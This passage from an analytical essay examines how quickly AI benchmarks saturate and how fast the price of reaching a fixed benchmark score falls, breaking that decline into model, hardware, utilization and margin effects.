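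Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, which is some indirect evidence that newer benchmarks saturate faster. If benchmarks had always saturated at the same yearly rate, and 54.5% had done so after five years, only about 27% would have done so after two. But the sample excludes old benchmarks that people stopped using, perhaps because models had mastered them, and the index may count some young benchmarks as saturated when all models do badly on them. The difference between the two age groups is also not statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rightly warns against treating it as a law of how benchmarks age.

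Benchmarks clearly have shorter lifetimes than in the days of MNIST and ImageNet. It is less clear whether lifetimes have kept shrinking since GLUE, which lasted nine months, because MMLU lasted over three years and GPQA about two. A wide range of difficulty helps a benchmark last, but only until models can do the hardest tasks. METR's programming and research tasks vary widely in length, yet by early 2026 the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026).

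### Rising scores and better methods

A saturated benchmark shows that AI systems have improved at its tasks, but not why. Between the first Tier 4 scores and Astra's, companies changed their methods and data and could use more compute, while Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems. Scores also depend on how much computation a model uses during the test. Epoch AI lets a model use up to a million tokens on each Tier 4 problem and run its own programs, so a model that makes good use of a long attempt has an advantage over one that answers quickly. Estimating how much each cause contributed to the 93-point rise would require knowing the compute and data used to train each model, which cannot be inferred from the scores.

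To isolate the effect of better methods, researchers could train each year's best published recipe on the same data with the same total compute, including post-training. They would then score all the models on one fixed test, with the same harness and the same amount of compute for answering. If the scores rose from year to year, better methods would be the cause.

Patel and Han's experiment with recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 comes close to this, but with small models and fairly easy questions. It could not have used the hardest benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much better. A model trained with a 2025 recipe and 10¹⁹ FLOP would probably also score close to zero, so the test would show no progress. Training every recipe with enough compute to solve such problems would cost far more.

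An easier substitute is to compare released models with similar training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a typical rise of about 0.4 units a year among such models. At that rate, a benchmark with an α of 5 would go from 10% to 90% in about 2.2 years without growth in training compute, compared with 1.6 years with it. Growth in compute therefore probably makes benchmarks saturate sooner, but many would become easy without it. The 0.4 figure also includes gains from better data, so it is a rough upper estimate of what methods alone contributed.

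## How fast the price of a fixed score falls

Once the best model reaches a score on a benchmark, cheaper models usually reach it later. Forecasters sometimes treat this fall in price as a sign of algorithmic progress. Companies publish their prices, which is an advantage over the training compute estimates in earlier sections. But the price of an answer depends on much more than how efficiently the developer trained the model.

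### Five tests, priced by the question

In the Epoch AI report *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original price (0.53⁴) is left after a year, which is about a 13-fold fall.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarize the report and give separate rates for some of the tests and for older and newer scores:

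| | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five tests | 47% | 13-fold |
| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| Any test, just after a model first reaches the score | 66% | 75-fold |
| Any test, two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The last two rows show how soon a new capability becomes cheap. If the quarterly price decline slows evenly (on a logarithmic scale) from 66% to 32% over two years, the price falls tenfold in about seven months, a hundredfold in about 16 months, and about 350-fold by the end. If the decline stayed at 66% a quarter, the price would fall 5,600-fold over the same two years.

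Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the early fall in price is just that premium disappearing. The slowing is pronounced in three of the five tests, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

The figures track how the price of a score falls as the score ages, not how prices change from one calendar year to the next. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* suggests that the slowing may mean AI progress is losing pace, or that expensive energy and chips made costs harder to cut in 2026, but the figures don't support either explanation. The price of a score first reached in 2026 could still fall by 66% in its first quarter.

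A smooth average also hides sudden drops. According to Tom's Hardware, the price on FrontierMath hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in mid-2026. On a mock version of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it fell much more steadily.

Roodman and Bye say the price of AI has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing and six times faster than that of computing. These ratios appear to compare logarithms, so a 13-fold annual fall in the price of AI implies a fall of about 1.5-fold a year for computing, which fits the long-run record.

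An earlier study by Epoch AI measured the price per token and found that it fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The fall can be uneven. In November 2023, matching GPT-4 Turbo's score on MMLU cost $15.00 per million tokens. The price was $3.50 by July 2024 and $0.18 in February 2025, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It fell 83-fold in 15 months, about 4-fold by July 2024 and a further 19-fold by February 2025.

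Roodman's newer study uses the cost of answering a question, which also reflects how many tokens a model writes.

### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 could reach it for $0.30 a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model from the same company, reached it just under 18 months later for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. This case is unusually steep. At the study's average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in that time.

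Tom's Hardware gives the 75% threshold for this example but says elsewhere that the study tracked models scoring at least 81.25%. The two numbers may describe the same threshold. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and 81.25% is exactly three quarters of the way from 25% to 100%. Roodman and Bye give 75% for the comparison between o3 and Luna.

The starting date is less certain. Roodman and Bye say OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025, but Epoch AI's table of model capabilities dates it to 16 April. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on 31 January, so they may have confused the two models. Using the April date would make the fall in price steeper.

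The end point is more uncertain because OpenAI cut Luna's price soon after launch. On 30 July 2026, the price fell by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts*. At the new price, $0.0004 buys at most 333 output tokens, compared with 67 at the old price. Since 67 tokens leave little room for working through a hard science question, the estimate probably uses the new price.

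If it does, the 725-fold fall is a fivefold price cut on a model already on sale, multiplied by a 145-fold fall from everything else. On a log scale, the price cut is about a quarter of the total. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cut came three weeks after launch. OpenAI had made the systems that run the model more efficient and was also under pressure from cheap Chinese models. Neither is an improvement in how OpenAI trained Luna.

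### Splitting a price fall into its parts

The price of an answer can be written as a product of separate parts:

price = (tokens × operations per token) / (operations per dollar × utilization × (1 − margin))

Operations per dollar refers to a chip's peak speed, and the margin is the share of the price that the company keeps after paying for computation. In this invented example, each part changes over one year:

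| Part | Old | New | Cuts the price by a factor of | Share of the fall, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 27% |
| Operations per token | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 2.5 | 36% |
| Peak operations per dollar | 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 | 13% |
| Utilization | 20% | 25% | 1.25 | 9% |
| Margin | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 16% |
| Price per answer | 3.1 cents | 0.24 cents | 13 | 100% |

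The total matches Roodman's yearly rate, but the model accounts for a factor of only 5, through shorter answers and fewer operations per token. Chips, utilization and margin account for the remaining factor of 2.6.

The example's hardware gain is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, a gain of roughly 1.5-fold a year. Operations per dollar may understate the benefit for running models, though, since speed also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

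Better software for running the model can also raise utilization. OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), says it used GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger model in the same family, to spread requests more evenly across machines and speed up the calculation that produces each token. Sol found work that the chips could do in advance, do in parallel or skip. These changes make an existing model cheaper to run without retraining.

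Margins are the hardest part to measure, because companies rarely publish them for individual models. Fortune (2026) reports that between 1 August and early September, the effective price of OpenAI's models fell 38% and that of Anthropic's fell 22%. Competition is one likely cause, but better serving software or customers switching to smaller models could have the same effect. Margins can also be negative if a company sells answers for less than the computation costs, so the price can fall with no technical improvement. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, asked how much of the fall in price comes from investors covering these losses.

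Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove two of these parts in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open models, which many companies can run and sell, so competition should keep margins thin. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a decline of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes this figure alongside Ho and colleagues' and Amodei's estimates.

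The three estimates are close, at 2.7-, 3- and 4-fold a year, but they only weakly confirm one another. Ho and colleagues estimated how much less compute it takes to train a model, while Gundlach and colleagues started from the price of running one. The threefold figure from Gundlach and colleagues could still include gains from better serving software, and the developers of open models may have trained them on closed models' answers.

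Roodman's 13-fold figure is not corrected for hardware gains. Dividing it by a hardware gain of 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year leaves roughly 9- to 10-fold, which still includes changes in profit margins.

### Cheap answers from expensive training

Even the part of the price fall that comes from the model does not measure training efficiency. A model's running cost depends largely on its size, and a developer can make up for a smaller size with more training.

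Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the old model in the invented example has 125 billion parameters and the new one has 50 billion. Suppose the developer trained the old model on 2 trillion tokens and the new one on 10 trillion. By the formula 6 × N × D, training compute doubled from 1.5 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though the answer became 13 times cheaper.

That can be a sensible trade. If the developer sells billions of answers, a small saving on each adds up to far more than the extra training costs. But anyone who used the price to measure training efficiency would conclude that efficiency had improved 13-fold, when training had used more compute.

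Likewise, the price of a distilled model's answers doesn't have to include the cost of training its teacher. A company that built the teacher for other customers may charge only for running the small model. The price could then fall steeply even if reaching that capability for the first time still cost as much as before.

The cost of training the leading language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Hindustan Times. Retraining an old model can still become far cheaper over the same years, as it did for GPT-2.

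Price can also understate progress in training. A company with a better method may use it to build a more capable model at the same price, or keep the saving as profit. The price of a high test score that its older models had already reached might then hardly change.

### Tests and real work

Developers can lower the price of a test score by training small models for that kind of test. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI randomized parts of some tests to make this harder, and that prices fell faster on the tests it left unchanged. This suggests that some of the measured fall comes from training for the test. Such training doesn't explain the whole fall, since prices also fell on the randomized tests.

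Real work also has costs that a multiple-choice test leaves out. Mira, another reader of the summary, pointed to retries, supporting software, and the person who approves the result, and expected the price of a completed task to fall much more slowly. For example, if an attempt costs $1, checking it takes $10 worth of a person's time, and half the attempts succeed, each success costs $22. Making the attempt ten times cheaper lowers that by only 8%, to $20.20. Raising the success rate from 50% to 90% would save much more, because fewer failed attempts would need checking.

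Tests of longer tasks come closer to this measure. OpenAI says Luna outperforms Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower. If that holds outside the test, the fall in price is useful well beyond science questions. But the comparison is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't measure the cost of each task whose result a customer accepts.

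The cheapest model that reaches a fixed score also differs from the one people use for the hardest work. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks had risen while the price of reaching any given score fell. Newer models can use much more computation on each answer, so a user who always wants the best result may pay more every year.

Higher spending does not seem to explain all the improvement in the best models, however. Redwood Research found that the length of task AI systems can complete still doubled around every three months under the strictest cost limit it examined. But the models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of each length, which would make long tasks look more affordable than they are.

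Some work has no price to track yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on its index of many benchmarks.
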